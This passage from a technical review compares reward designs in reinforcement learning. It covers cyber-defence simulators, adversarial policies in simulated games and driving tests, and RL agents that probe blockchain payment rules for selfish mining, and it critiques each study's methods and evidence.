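| Default reward per step, median | −0.97 | −0.96 | −1.09 |

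The 95% intervals for the first row are 1.24–1.34 for the sparse positive reward and 1.31–1.51 for the default reward. They overlap slightly, but there could still be a real difference. If the two sets of runs are independent, the intervals imply a difference of about 0.12, give or take 0.11. The sparse positive reward is probably better on this measure, but only by around one compromised computer in every eight steps.

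The second row shows conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of episodes (50 out of 1,000). The default reward does clearly better on this measure. Its agents also let the intruder disrupt the operational server only about 3 times per 100 episodes, compared with about 28 for agents trained with the sparse positive reward.

The sparse positive reward looks much better when measured by privileged access, which means administrator-level control of a computer. Agents trained with it allowed 22 cases per episode, nearly all on user computers, while agents trained with the default reward allowed 34, mostly in the enterprise subnet. The choice between the two rewards depends on how bad an operator considers a disruption compared with a case of privileged access. If all cases count equally, the default reward is preferable only when one disruption is worse than about 47 cases.

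The penalties in the default reward help to explain which computers its agents restore most often. The penalty is 0.1 for each step a user computer is compromised and 1 for restoring it, so on these penalties alone, restoring it is worthwhile only if it would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. The penalty for a compromised enterprise computer is 1 per step, so restoring it becomes worthwhile much sooner. Agents with the default reward restored enterprise computers 57 times per episode and user computers 16 times. Agents with the sparse positive reward restored enterprise computers 3 times and user computers 63 times.

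Penalising disruption directly did not reliably prevent it. Agents trained with the sparse negative reward, which penalised only disruption, allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, the most for any reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that agents trained with simple rewards may allow disruptions because they explore poorly, which tuning could fix. Alternatively, the best way to protect the server in this simulator may be to sacrifice enterprise computers and keep the intruder stuck near its target. They think that strategy would be unacceptable in practice, but that depends on what the enterprise computers do.

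Rankings in a later competition, CAGE 4, also depend on what the score includes. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator deducts a point for each order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation. It deducts the point even if it discards the order because the defender is still busy. This penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of two standard defenders used for comparison. It also accounted for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between KEEP and the other defender, so most of that gap came from how often each tried to restore computers.

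### Sign, detail and scale

The rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan contain only penalties, so the negative sign could be the cause. To check, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which makes it 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also turned the dense negative reward into +1 for each clean computer. Episodes always last 100 steps, so neither change affects the best policy. These are the scores for ten computers in the extended version.

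| Reward | Intruder first | Defender first | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sparse positive minus 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| Dense positive | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

Changing the sign made little difference, while the gap between simple and dense rewards remained.

A second test added a wider range of constants to the sparse positive reward, and at first these changed performance considerably. Bates and colleagues traced this to their PPO library, which applies one limit to the combined size of the policy and value updates. The constants produced large value errors, so the limit also cut the policy's updates. Most of the differences disappeared after they gave the policy and the value estimates separate networks and separate limits, and tuned further.

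The same mechanism might explain part of the dense rewards' failure. With 50 compromised computers, the dense negative reward is −50 per step, and the value of that state can be thousands below zero. Under the sparse positive reward, no value can exceed 100. This difference in scale grows with the size of the network, as did the gap in the results. Neither test divided the dense rewards by the number of computers, so the experiments do not separate the effect of detail from the effect of scale.

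Tuning could therefore change the comparison. With default settings, ten computers, no decoys and the defender moving first, the sparse positive reward scored 3.91, and only 10 of 25 runs were optimal. With the modified and tuned PPO, it scored 0.90 and all 25 runs were optimal. But with decoys and alternating order, the new settings worsened the score from 0.99 to 2.69. The main comparison also used untuned settings in MiniCAGE, where the *SoK* experiments described earlier showed that agents are sensitive to these settings.

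### How reliable was training?

Bates and colleagues used two measures of reliability. The first, dispersion across time, is meant to show how smoothly an agent improves. It is the interquartile range, within a moving window, of the changes in return from one evaluation to the next. For PPO agents in Yawning Titan, it was at least 20 times higher with the dense rewards than with the simple ones. For DQN agents, it was about six to eight times higher with the dense rewards than with the two simple ones that reward a clean network.

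But the formula uses each agent's own training return, and the dense returns cover a much wider range. Unless the returns were first put on a common scale, some of the difference comes from that wider range. A low figure also does not mean that an agent is learning well. The sparse negative reward had one of the lowest figures, probably because its return hardly changed.

The second measure, dispersion across runs, is meant to show whether different seeds give similar results. For each run i, it takes the average return Rᵢ over the last fifth of training and normalises it:

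R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The measure is the spread of the middle half of these values. If μ and σ come from the same runs, dividing by σ removes the very spread that the measure should capture. Runs with returns of 80, 90 and 100 would get the same result as runs with returns of 0, 50 and 100.

This measure does not show an advantage for the sparse positive reward, which ties with the dense negative reward at 0.12 in Yawning Titan and does worse than the default in MiniCAGE, with 0.46 against 0.31. The number of optimal runs is better evidence, and it strongly favours the simple rewards when the order of play is fixed. In a summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues write that agents with the simplest rewards are "far more reproducibly trained". That is a fair description of the Yawning Titan results with a fixed order of play, but the MiniCAGE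 results do not support it.

### The earlier studies

The same team had published two smaller studies. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared sparse positive, sparse negative and dense negative rewards in Yawning Titan. Its scores for 50 computers are identical to those in the 2026 paper, so the two papers probably share runs, which would mean the later one is not an independent replication.

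The 2025 paper is useful because it shows where the sparse positive reward fails. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, it cannot prevent an attack, only repair the damage on its next turn. The network is clean at the end of a step only if the intruder happens to do nothing, which it does 10% of the time. In this setting, the dense reward did better in the three larger networks:

| Computers | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
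|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

In the 2026 paper, adding a penalty for losing every computer brought all 25 runs on the ten-computer network to the optimum of 0.90.

The first study, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* by Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), changed the default reward in CAGE 2 and scored all agents with the original one. It calls the original reward sparse, while the 2026 paper calls it dense. Each version had 15 runs. Dividing all penalties by ten barely changed the final score against an intruder that heads straight for the server, but lowered it from −17.0 to −43.7 against one that explores each subnet first, even though this scaling does not change which policy is best. Small positive rewards for steps without a penalty made little difference, and a bonus for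 reaching unpredictable states slightly lowered the scores.

### When detailed rewards help

Detailed rewards are most useful when an agent rarely succeeds by chance. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason. Suppose only the goal earns a reward, all value estimates start at 0, and the algorithm updates every state once per round. Each round then spreads the reward's effect one step further from the goal. If an agent starts 20 steps away, its starting state has a positive value only after 20 rounds. Adding a reward at the halfway point would cut this to 10 rounds.

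Network defence is an easy case for simple rewards because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the defender begins at the goal and has to stay there. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied the harder case of an agent that has to find its goal. A simulated robot arm had to touch a target. One reward depended on the distance to the target, while the other, simpler one was −1 per step until the arm got there. Agents learned faster with the distance reward, but after training, those with the simple reward reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one. The simple reward worked only if the untrained agent hit the target often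 enough by chance, and Vasan and colleagues suggest ten hits in 20,000 steps as a rule of thumb.

That threshold would not have predicted the failure in Yawning Titan. The intruder does nothing on its first turn in about 20 of the 200 episodes in 20,000 steps, so even a random defender would earn the reward at least about 20 times. But it would get those rewards whatever it did, so it would learn nothing from them. A simple reward has to be frequent enough and depend on the agent's actions.

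Extra detail in the reward can also shorten training. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained PPO defenders in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 with a small bonus for actions that a language model recommended. After 100,000 steps in CAGE 2, agents facing the direct intruder scored −61.3 with the bonus and −89.7 without it. By 300,000 steps, the gap had narrowed, with scores of −17.9 and −21.5. The bonus also worked better than the versions of potential-based shaping that they tried. They judged all agents by the simulator's own reward, so the results show faster progress on that reward but not necessarily fewer compromised computers.

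## How does the attacker's reward change the failures found in games and simulated driving?

An attacker learns to cause whichever failure earns the most reward, which may not be the kind the tester had in mind.

In the best-known early example, Gleave and colleagues studied simulated robots that play physical games against each other. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against old versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for only 20 million steps against one fixed victim, and its only reward came at the end of the episode and depended on whether it won or lost. The team ran the hyperparameter search described earlier on two of the games and used the resulting settings in all of them. The attackers' win rates below are for the best of five runs.

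### Attackers rewarded only for winning

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner does not get there. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while an attacker playing the blocker won 86%. The attacker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

A blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of the time, so lying down was not enough to win. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the attacker, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the attacker. The reward was the same whether the attacker blocked the runner or the runner fell over by itself, so training did not favor blocking.

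In the sumo game, a player that falls loses, so an attacker cannot win by lying down. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attackers won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also changed the rules of sumo to allow attacks without physical contact. In the original game, the episode was a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. The researchers counted such a fall as a win for the opponent. Their attackers received a negative reward for a tie, so training under the original rule would have discouraged such attacks.

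These results don't isolate the effect of the win condition, because the games also differ in their tasks, victims and starting positions. The sumo rule explains why the attacker stayed off the ground, but not why it knelt or why kneeling worked so well against one victim. The robot's body also matters, since attackers won much less often when four-legged robots played sumo.

Changing the victim can change the attack, even when the game and the reward stay the same. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the attacker that lay on the ground, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first attacker had before the retraining. The new attacker also lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

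### Rewarding likely collisions

It is harder to say who has lost in traffic than in a game, because either party may be at fault for a collision. Adaptive stress testing, first used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The attacker controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the size of the car's sensor errors.

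The reward has three parts. At each step before a collision, the attacker receives a penalty that is larger for more unusual actions. A collision ends the episode with no further penalty. If time runs out without a collision, the attacker loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

If the step penalties add up to 40 in one collision and 90 in another, the returns are −40 and −90, while an episode that ends with the pedestrian two metres away scores below −12,000. Any collision therefore scores far higher than none, and the collision that needs the least unusual behaviour scores highest, regardless of who was to blame.

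Koren and colleagues tried three starting situations. In two of them, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped onto the road. The team attributed the unhelpful results to having counted every collision as a failure.

### Changing only the reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tests two changes to this reward. One favours collisions in which the car drove improperly, and the other favours failures that differ from those already found.

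They judged the car's driving by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and for how road users must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules on more than a chosen share of the steps. They also replaced the distance penalty with one based on that share. They then used TRPO to train one attacker with each reward and collected the collisions from 1,000 episodes per attacker. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. With the modified reward, it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the steps.

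Corso and colleagues measured fault with the same rules that they used in the reward, so an engineer who defined fault differently might find their results less convincing. In their example of a collision that was the car's fault, a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, and it failed to stop because of sensor errors that the attacker controlled. An engineer could blame the car for relying on its sensors, or could decide that no driver would have done better with such readings.

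The other change was a bonus for collisions whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. Each path was divided into the same number of segments, and the dissimilarity between two paths was the average distance between the centres of matching segments. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 6 metres apart, the dissimilarity is 3 metres.

The bonus can change which collision has the higher return. In an invented example, the likelier of the two collisions above has a return of −40, the other has a return of −90, and the bonus is 10 points per metre of difference from earlier collisions. If the likelier collision differs by 1 metre and the other by 8 metres, their returns become −30 and −10, so the less likely collision now has the higher return.

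Corso and colleagues tested this bonus with two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. A failure occurred when the front car came too close to a pedestrian or the two cars came too close to each other. The search returned 25 failures with each reward.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and car, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
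| Pedestrian and car, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the front car typically stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it, which the car could not have avoided. With the dissimilarity reward, the search also found cases in which the front car braked too little or the second car followed too closely. Both searches used the same scenario, method and number of iterations, so comparing them gives much better evidence that the reward affects the failures found than comparing Gleave and colleagues' games does.

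The experiment covered only one scenario, and Corso and colleagues give a single count for each reward, so it is unclear how much the counts would vary if they repeated the search. The totals are equal only because they set the number of failures to return at 25. The original search may also have found other kinds of failure and left them out because they scored lower. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and does not train a neural network.

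The car was also easy to fool. It used the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for staying in lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues adapted the formula to account for pedestrians, and they say their version is not safe.

Even with the dissimilarity reward, pedestrians caused 60% of the failures. The reward depends only on where the cars and people went, so the attacker still earns it when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car from a new direction. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work. Rewards for variety have since become common for attackers of language models too.

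### When guidance helps and when it misleads

The distance penalty in adaptive stress testing is a form of reward shaping that guides the attacker towards a collision before it has caused one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) compares three search methods without this penalty: deep reinforcement learning, Monte Carlo tree search and go-explore, an algorithm that stores points it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there.

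| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| With distance penalty, pedestrian starts 4 m from the middle of the car's lane | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |
| No distance penalty, pedestrian starts 6 m away | None | Found failures | Found failures |
| The same, with twice as many steps | None | None | Found failures |

Of the three methods, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely collision in the easiest scenario, but it found none within 100 iterations in the other two scenarios. An attacker that has not yet caused a collision receives the same final penalty every time, so it can improve its reward only by avoiding unusual actions. It therefore learns to behave normally, which makes a collision less likely. A failure to find collisions may reflect the limits of the search more than the safety of the car.

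However, the pedestrian's starting position changed along with the reward. In the easiest scenario, average behaviour was enough to cause a collision, while the others required unlikely actions. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difficulty came from removing the distance penalty. The comparison between the second and third scenarios is cleaner because only the length and number of steps changed.

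Guidance can also lead the attacker away from failures. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied this in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that had led CARLA's public ranking of driving systems. The attacker could control the weather, a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the tested car.

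The researchers first repeated a 2023 experiment by Haq and colleagues, in which an attacker based on Q-learning had beaten random actions. They found that this advantage depended on how the software detected violations such as collisions. On a straight road, the random method averaged 1.7 violations per run when detection relied on distances alone, but 6.2 when it also used the simulator's collision sensors. The Q-learning attacker, which already used those sensors, averaged 6.15. Across all three routes, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable when both had equally good detection.

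Giamattei and colleagues then trained a DQN attacker only to make the tested car hit the vehicle in front. For this aim, they kept the earlier reward, which rises as the two vehicles get closer and gives a million points for a collision. Over 20 runs per route, the DQN attacker caused about twice as many collisions as random actions on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route.

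On the left-turn route, the DQN attacker learned during training to steer so that the vehicles came closer together and stayed close, but this did not lead to more collisions. Random steering mostly cancelled out, so the vehicle in front drove straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and partly blocked the lane. TransFuser then often ran into it. On the other two routes, steering towards the tested car also led the vehicle in front into obstacles, so rewarding closeness also served the aim of causing collisions.

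The reward for closeness was at most about 100 points per step, so an attacker would have to stay close for 10,000 steps to earn as much as from one collision. A collision was therefore almost certainly still the best outcome under this reward. The problem was probably that the attacker learned mainly from the closeness reward, because it came at every step while collisions were rare. Rewards of such different sizes may also have made the values harder to learn. Giamattei and colleagues did not train DQN with another reward on these routes, so they based their explanation on the vehicles' paths and distances. The algorithm also mattered, because Q-learning with the same reward did no better than random actions on any route.

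### Recent comparisons

Two recent studies support Corso and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding an attacker for any collision is a poor way to find useful ones. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to drive one car on a simulated two-lane motorway. They counted a collision as valid only if the attacker had left enough distance when it began a manoeuvre such as cutting in or braking, and they gave it a bonus only for valid collisions. Against both driving agents tested, this attacker found more distinct valid failures than an earlier one by Doreste and colleagues, which received a reward for every collision.

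Even an evolutionary search over fixed sequences of actions, which could not react to the tested car, beat the attacker rewarded for every collision. The comparison of rewards is imperfect because the two attackers came from different teams and may differ in other ways. Humeniuk and colleagues also judged validity by the same rule they had built into their own reward.

Their main result, a 60–70% increase in valid failures, comes from an added search rather than from the reward. This search varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds, which the attacker itself could not choose. A reward can only select among failures that are possible from the given starting conditions. The number of failures is also a poor measure of their variety. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 distinct failures per tested agent into about 12 patterns.

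Qiu, Xu and colleagues (*AED*, 2025) trained attackers with a separate reward for each of three accident types: collisions while the tested car changes lanes to the left, the same to the right, and rear-end collisions. They compared these with attackers that all used one hand-made reward, and counted only accidents for which the tested car was responsible. Over three training runs, the attackers sharing one reward usually found one or two of the accident types, while those with separate rewards found close to three.

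The design favours the separate rewards, because each of their three runs targeted a different type of accident while the hand-made reward stayed the same. The percentages of episodes with each type of accident are more informative, and are given here for two attackers against one of the tested planning programs.

| Accident type | Motorway, single reward | Motorway, separate rewards | Roundabout, single reward | Roundabout, separate rewards |
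|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 34.2% | 100% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Right lane change | 39.6% | 95.0% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Rear-end | 2.3% | 60.6% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

On the motorway, a tester who used only the single reward could easily have concluded that this program hardly ever caused rear-end collisions. In the roundabout, the choice of reward made little difference, but against another planning program the single reward produced more rear-end collisions, 13.9% compared with 3.3%.

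Some of the motorway advantage may come from extra tuning. For each accident type, a person chose the best of six rewards written by a language model, and a further training stage then discouraged unwanted accidents. With only the reward written for left lane changes, for example, 37% of the recorded episodes ended in the intended accident and 62% in accidents that were not the tested car's fault. The further training stage raised the share of intended accidents to 89%.

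Other recent studies measure only how often the attacker succeeds. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared three attacker rewards in three of the games that Gleave and colleagues had used and in three motorway tasks. The first reward depended only on winning or losing, the second used a more detailed objective that was the same for every victim, and the third was specific to the victim. Their success rates, in that order, were 37%, 51% and 60% in sumo, and 28%, 41% and 51% in a task with a motorway exit. The three rewards ranked the same way in all six tasks.

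The victim-specific reward had gone through several rounds of trial and selection, so part of its advantage may again come from tuning. Jiang and colleagues do not break the results down by type of failure, so a higher success rate could mean that the attacker found a new weakness or that it exploited a known one more reliably. Their results also differ from earlier ones in You Shall Not Pass, where their attacker with the win-or-lose reward succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 86% for the best of Gleave and colleagues' five runs.

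The choice of reward can also matter less when the victim's task is harder. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents to attack victims in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated traffic. They compared their own reward with a traditional one. On two StarCraft maps, their reward lowered the victims' win rate by about 80%, while the traditional one lowered it by 15–20%. On the hardest map, both lowered it by about 90%. Peng and colleagues found that victims with harder tasks were easier to disrupt, so almost any sensible reward may have been enough to disrupt the victims on that map.

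## How do a blockchain's payment rules change the attacks that are found?

In the driving experiments, testers wrote the attacker's reward themselves, whereas in blockchain research the reward is already part of the system being tested. A blockchain such as Bitcoin is a shared record of payments that no central body runs. It pays the people who maintain it, and it stays secure only if enough of them follow its rules. Researchers train an agent to earn as much of this pay as possible and check whether breaking the rules earns more than following them. If it does, the blockchain's designers can change the payment rule, which also changes the attacker's reward.

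### How withholding work can pay

Miners maintain the record. Their computers search for the solution to a puzzle, and whoever finds one adds a block of payments to the chain and collects a reward. A miner with 30% of the computing power finds about 30% of the blocks. Honest miners publish each block immediately and build on the longest chain they know. If two blocks compete for the same place, only one stays in the chain, and the miner of the other earns nothing for it.

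In selfish mining, a miner temporarily keeps some blocks secret so that others waste work on blocks that later drop out of the chain. Suppose miners find 100 blocks, 30 of them the attacker's, and each of those 30 displaces an honest block. The chain then contains the attacker's 30 blocks and 40 honest ones, so the attacker has 43% of the chain. This is the upper limit in Bitcoin for an attacker who finds 30% of the blocks. A real attacker usually gets less, because some of its own secret blocks also drop out.

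The attacker's gain also depends on how many other miners build on its block when an honest miner publishes a competing block at the same time. If half of them do, the original selfish-mining strategy pays off once the attacker has 25% of the computing power.

### Attackers trained on Bitcoin and Ethereum

In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained an agent on Bitcoin because earlier researchers had already calculated the best strategy for a single attacker. The agent used a variant of DQN to decide when to publish, withhold or abandon its blocks. Half of the other miners were assumed to build on the agent's chain when it tied with another. Under this assumption, the agent learned to mine honestly when it had less than 25% of the computing power. When it had more, its share of the rewards was within 1% of the optimum.

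The true threshold is slightly lower. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives 23.2% for the best possible strategy. An attacker just above the threshold gains very little, so a trained agent can easily miss it.

Unlike Bitcoin, Ethereum then gave partial rewards for some blocks that had dropped out of the chain. There were too many possible states for researchers to calculate the best strategy exactly. Hou and colleagues' agent learned to hold on to its secret blocks more persistently than the best Bitcoin strategy does. For most attackers with 25–45% of the computing power, this earned 0.4–1.0% more than the Bitcoin strategy. Hou and colleagues attribute the persistence to the partial rewards, which go to honest miners when an attack fails.

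Two payment rules that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Ethereum's developers planned to add Casper FFG, a system in which participants vote to make blocks final and lose money if they vote for the losing side. An earlier analysis had found that voters with less than a third of the votes could not gain by voting dishonestly. Hou and colleagues trained an agent that could both mine and vote in a simplified version of the system. It learned to use blocks it had kept secret to put honest voters on the losing side, which raised its share of the voting rewards by up to 30%.

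### Several attackers at once

These results assume one attacker among honest miners. If several miners learn at the same time, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Hou and colleagues used PPO for this case and found that the best strategy for a lone attacker was no longer stable, because an agent trained against a miner using that strategy earned more than it would have by using the same strategy.

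When there were three learning agents, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly. In one experiment, where each agent had about 17% of the computing power, one began to attack more often, lost income and soon returned to honest mining.

Hou and colleagues tried to make attacks easy to find by giving agents a small bonus for withholding blocks during part of the training. PPO had performed poorly with its default settings, so they also trained for longer, used larger batches and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.997. They write that the results "suggest (but do not prove)" that selfish mining is unprofitable with three or more strategic miners. A better search might still find a profitable strategy.

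They also noted that nobody had observed selfish mining in practice, but that has since changed, at least in part. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) describes a selfish mining campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero by miners from the Qubic network, although the miners did not keep a majority of the computing power or consistently follow the textbook strategy.

### Income or share of income?

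A miner presumably wants to maximize daily earnings, which Hou and colleagues call absolute reward. But most research on selfish mining, including their own experiments with one attacker, uses relative reward, the attacker's share of all rewards. They argue that the two are interchangeable in Bitcoin over moderate periods.

Their argument depends on how Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle. Bitcoin does this every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, to keep the chain growing by one block every ten minutes on average. Selfish mining wastes blocks, so at first the chain grows more slowly and everyone earns less. The next adjustment makes the puzzle easier, and the chain returns to its normal speed.

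Let A be the number of the attacker's blocks that stay in the chain in one adjustment period, H the number of honest blocks that stay, and W the number of wasted blocks. The attacker's share is A / (A + H). Its average income per ten minutes over n periods, in block rewards, is

A / (A + H + W/n).

As n grows, W/n approaches zero and the income approaches the share. Suppose an attacker has 40% of the computing power, and each period has A = 48, H = 52 and W = 30.

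| Adjustment periods | Honest income | Selfish income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Selfish mining loses money in the first period but is ahead by the end of the second. Hou and colleagues prove that with one attacker, the difference between share and income after n periods is at most 1/n. After a year, or 26 periods, the difference is therefore below four percentage points.

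An attacker that plans several months ahead can thus usually maximise either quantity and arrive at much the same strategy. One exception is an attacker that plans for only one period, for whom honest mining earns the most. Another is when strategies' shares are so close that the remaining difference could change their order. The proof also assumes that the total computing power stays constant. It concerns only the best strategy, and Hou and colleagues do not compare agents trained on each objective, so training could still go better with one than with the other, as with reward scaling.

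### Lower pay for work done out of sequence

When the payment per block varies, a miner's share of blocks is no longer interchangeable with its income. *Tailstorm* (Keller, Glickenhaus and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a payment rule to discourage withholding.

Tailstorm builds on the B_k protocol, in which miners need k puzzle solutions to complete each block. They can work on these solutions in parallel, so less work is wasted when two miners succeed at about the same time. In Tailstorm, a solution can also refer to an earlier one for the same block. The solutions mostly form a single line when everyone publishes immediately, but the line splits into branches if someone withholds a solution, because others cannot refer to it.

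Each solution earns d/k, where d is the length of the longest line. With k = 8, each solution in a single line of eight earns 1. If the longest line has six, each of the eight solutions earns 0.75, regardless of who caused the split.

The cut is the same for everyone, so it does not affect anyone's share. Suppose an attacker with 30% of the computing power finds three of the eight solutions in a chain whose longest line has six. Its share is 3/8 = 37.5%, so the attack looks successful because this is above 30%. But the attacker earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, less than the average of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from honest mining. Keller and colleagues therefore trained attackers on normalised reward, which divides the attacker's pay by the number of solutions in the chain. Here it is 2.25/8 = 28.1%, below the 30% for honest mining.

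The researchers trained 1,292 attack policies using PPO with k = 8 and kept the best one for each setting. They then estimated the smallest share of computing power at which breaking the rules is profitable. A higher share means the protocol is more resistant. The columns show how many honest miners follow the attacker in a tie.

| Protocol | 5% follow | 50% follow | 95% follow |
|---|---|---|---|
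| Bitcoin | 33.6% | 26.5% | 5% or less |
| B_k, constant pay | 22.2% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Tailstorm structure, constant pay | 28.9% | 28.6% | 21.7% |
| Tailstorm, discounted pay | 41.6% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

The versions in the last two rows differ only in their payment rule, so any difference between them shows its effect. Discounting raised the threshold by 12.7, 7.2 and 14.1 percentage points. The search put Bitcoin's threshold at 26.5% when half the miners follow the attacker, about three points above the known value of 23.2%. All three increases are larger than this error, although the search may have been less accurate for the more complicated protocols.

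The effect of the structure is less consistent. With constant pay, Tailstorm was much more resistant than Bitcoin when 95% of miners followed the attacker, but less resistant when only 5% did. It also did not outperform B_k at 95%. These results come from Keller and colleagues' own thresholds, and they contradict the paper's claim that Tailstorm consistently outperforms Bitcoin and B_k even with constant pay.

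Discounting can also give miners a new incentive to delay completing a block. Suppose seven of eight solutions form a line and one lies off it. Miners can complete the block now for a total reward of 7, or find a ninth solution, leave out the one off the line and collect 8. The reward per solution found is 7/8 = 0.875 if they complete the block now and 8/9 = 0.889 if they wait, so waiting pays about 1.6% more. This advantage lasts only until the difficulty adjusts, and Keller and colleagues call the result preliminary.

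### Cutting the pay of those responsible

Tailstorm's rule also punishes miners who did nothing wrong. *Parallel Proof-of-Work with DAG-Style Voting and Targeted Reward Discounting* (Keller, 2023) proposes a more selective rule. A solution can refer to several earlier ones, so branches can rejoin. A solution's pay depends on how many of the other solutions for the same block come before or after it along these references.

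For example, suppose each block needs five solutions and full pay for a solution is 1. The first three solutions form a line, and two miners then find the last two at the same time. Tailstorm's rule pays 0.8 for each of the five. The targeted rule pays 1 for each of the first three, which are connected to all four others, and 3/4 = 0.75 for each of the last two, which are connected to only three others.

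Keller trained attackers with PPO on four protocols in 15 settings each, with six hyperparameter combinations per setting, for 360 runs. The protocol with targeted discounts was the most resistant in every setting, followed by the one with Tailstorm's discounts and then Bitcoin. The parallel protocol with constant pay was less resistant than Bitcoin when few miners follow the attacker in a tie.

That last result corrected an earlier explanation by Keller and colleagues, who had blamed B_k's weakness on its rule that only the miner with the lowest-numbered solution may complete the block. When Keller removed the rule, the weakness remained. The earlier study had not tested this change alone, because its version with constant pay also arranged the solutions in a tree.

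It is harder to tell what causes the advantage of targeted discounts, because Keller changed both the payment rule and the way solutions refer to each other. Keller did not test the new structure with constant pay or with Tailstorm's discount. Of these comparisons, only the one between the two versions of Tailstorm changes the payment rule alone.

### Does an attacker need to earn more, or only lose less?

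In *Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol*, Doger and Ulukus (2025) reject normalised reward as a measure of security. In the Tailstorm example above, the attacker earned 2.25 instead of 2.4, a loss of 6%, while the honest miners earned 3.75 instead of 5.6, a loss of 33%. If mining becomes unprofitable, the honest miners will leave first. If they stay because each coin has become more valuable, the attacker also profits, and by more than its fair share.

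Both discounted protocols look much weaker when measured by share. Doger and Ulukus designed attacks by hand and calculated that withholding pays in Tailstorm for any attacker with more than 1/k of the computing power, where k is the number of solutions per block. With 50 solutions per block, that threshold is 2%. They also found that an attacker with more than one third of the computing power does better against targeted discounts than against Tailstorm's discounts. At that level, more than half of the solutions in the chain are the attacker's, so honest solutions have fewer connections and lose more pay.

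Normalised reward is the right measure of whether an attack earns more coins, and Keller assumes a fixed exchange rate. It is a poor measure of whether an attacker could drive out competitors by accepting a small loss, so the rankings of Tailstorm and the targeted rule apply only to attackers that want more coins.

The choice of measure does not explain every disagreement. With constant pay, share and normalised reward are the same. Yet for eight solutions per block, Doger and Ulukus's formula gives a threshold of 12.5%, while the best trained attacker needed at least 21.7%. The formula assumes a large number of solutions, and eight may be too few. If eight is enough, the trained attackers missed a better strategy.

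### Exact solutions and changing rewards

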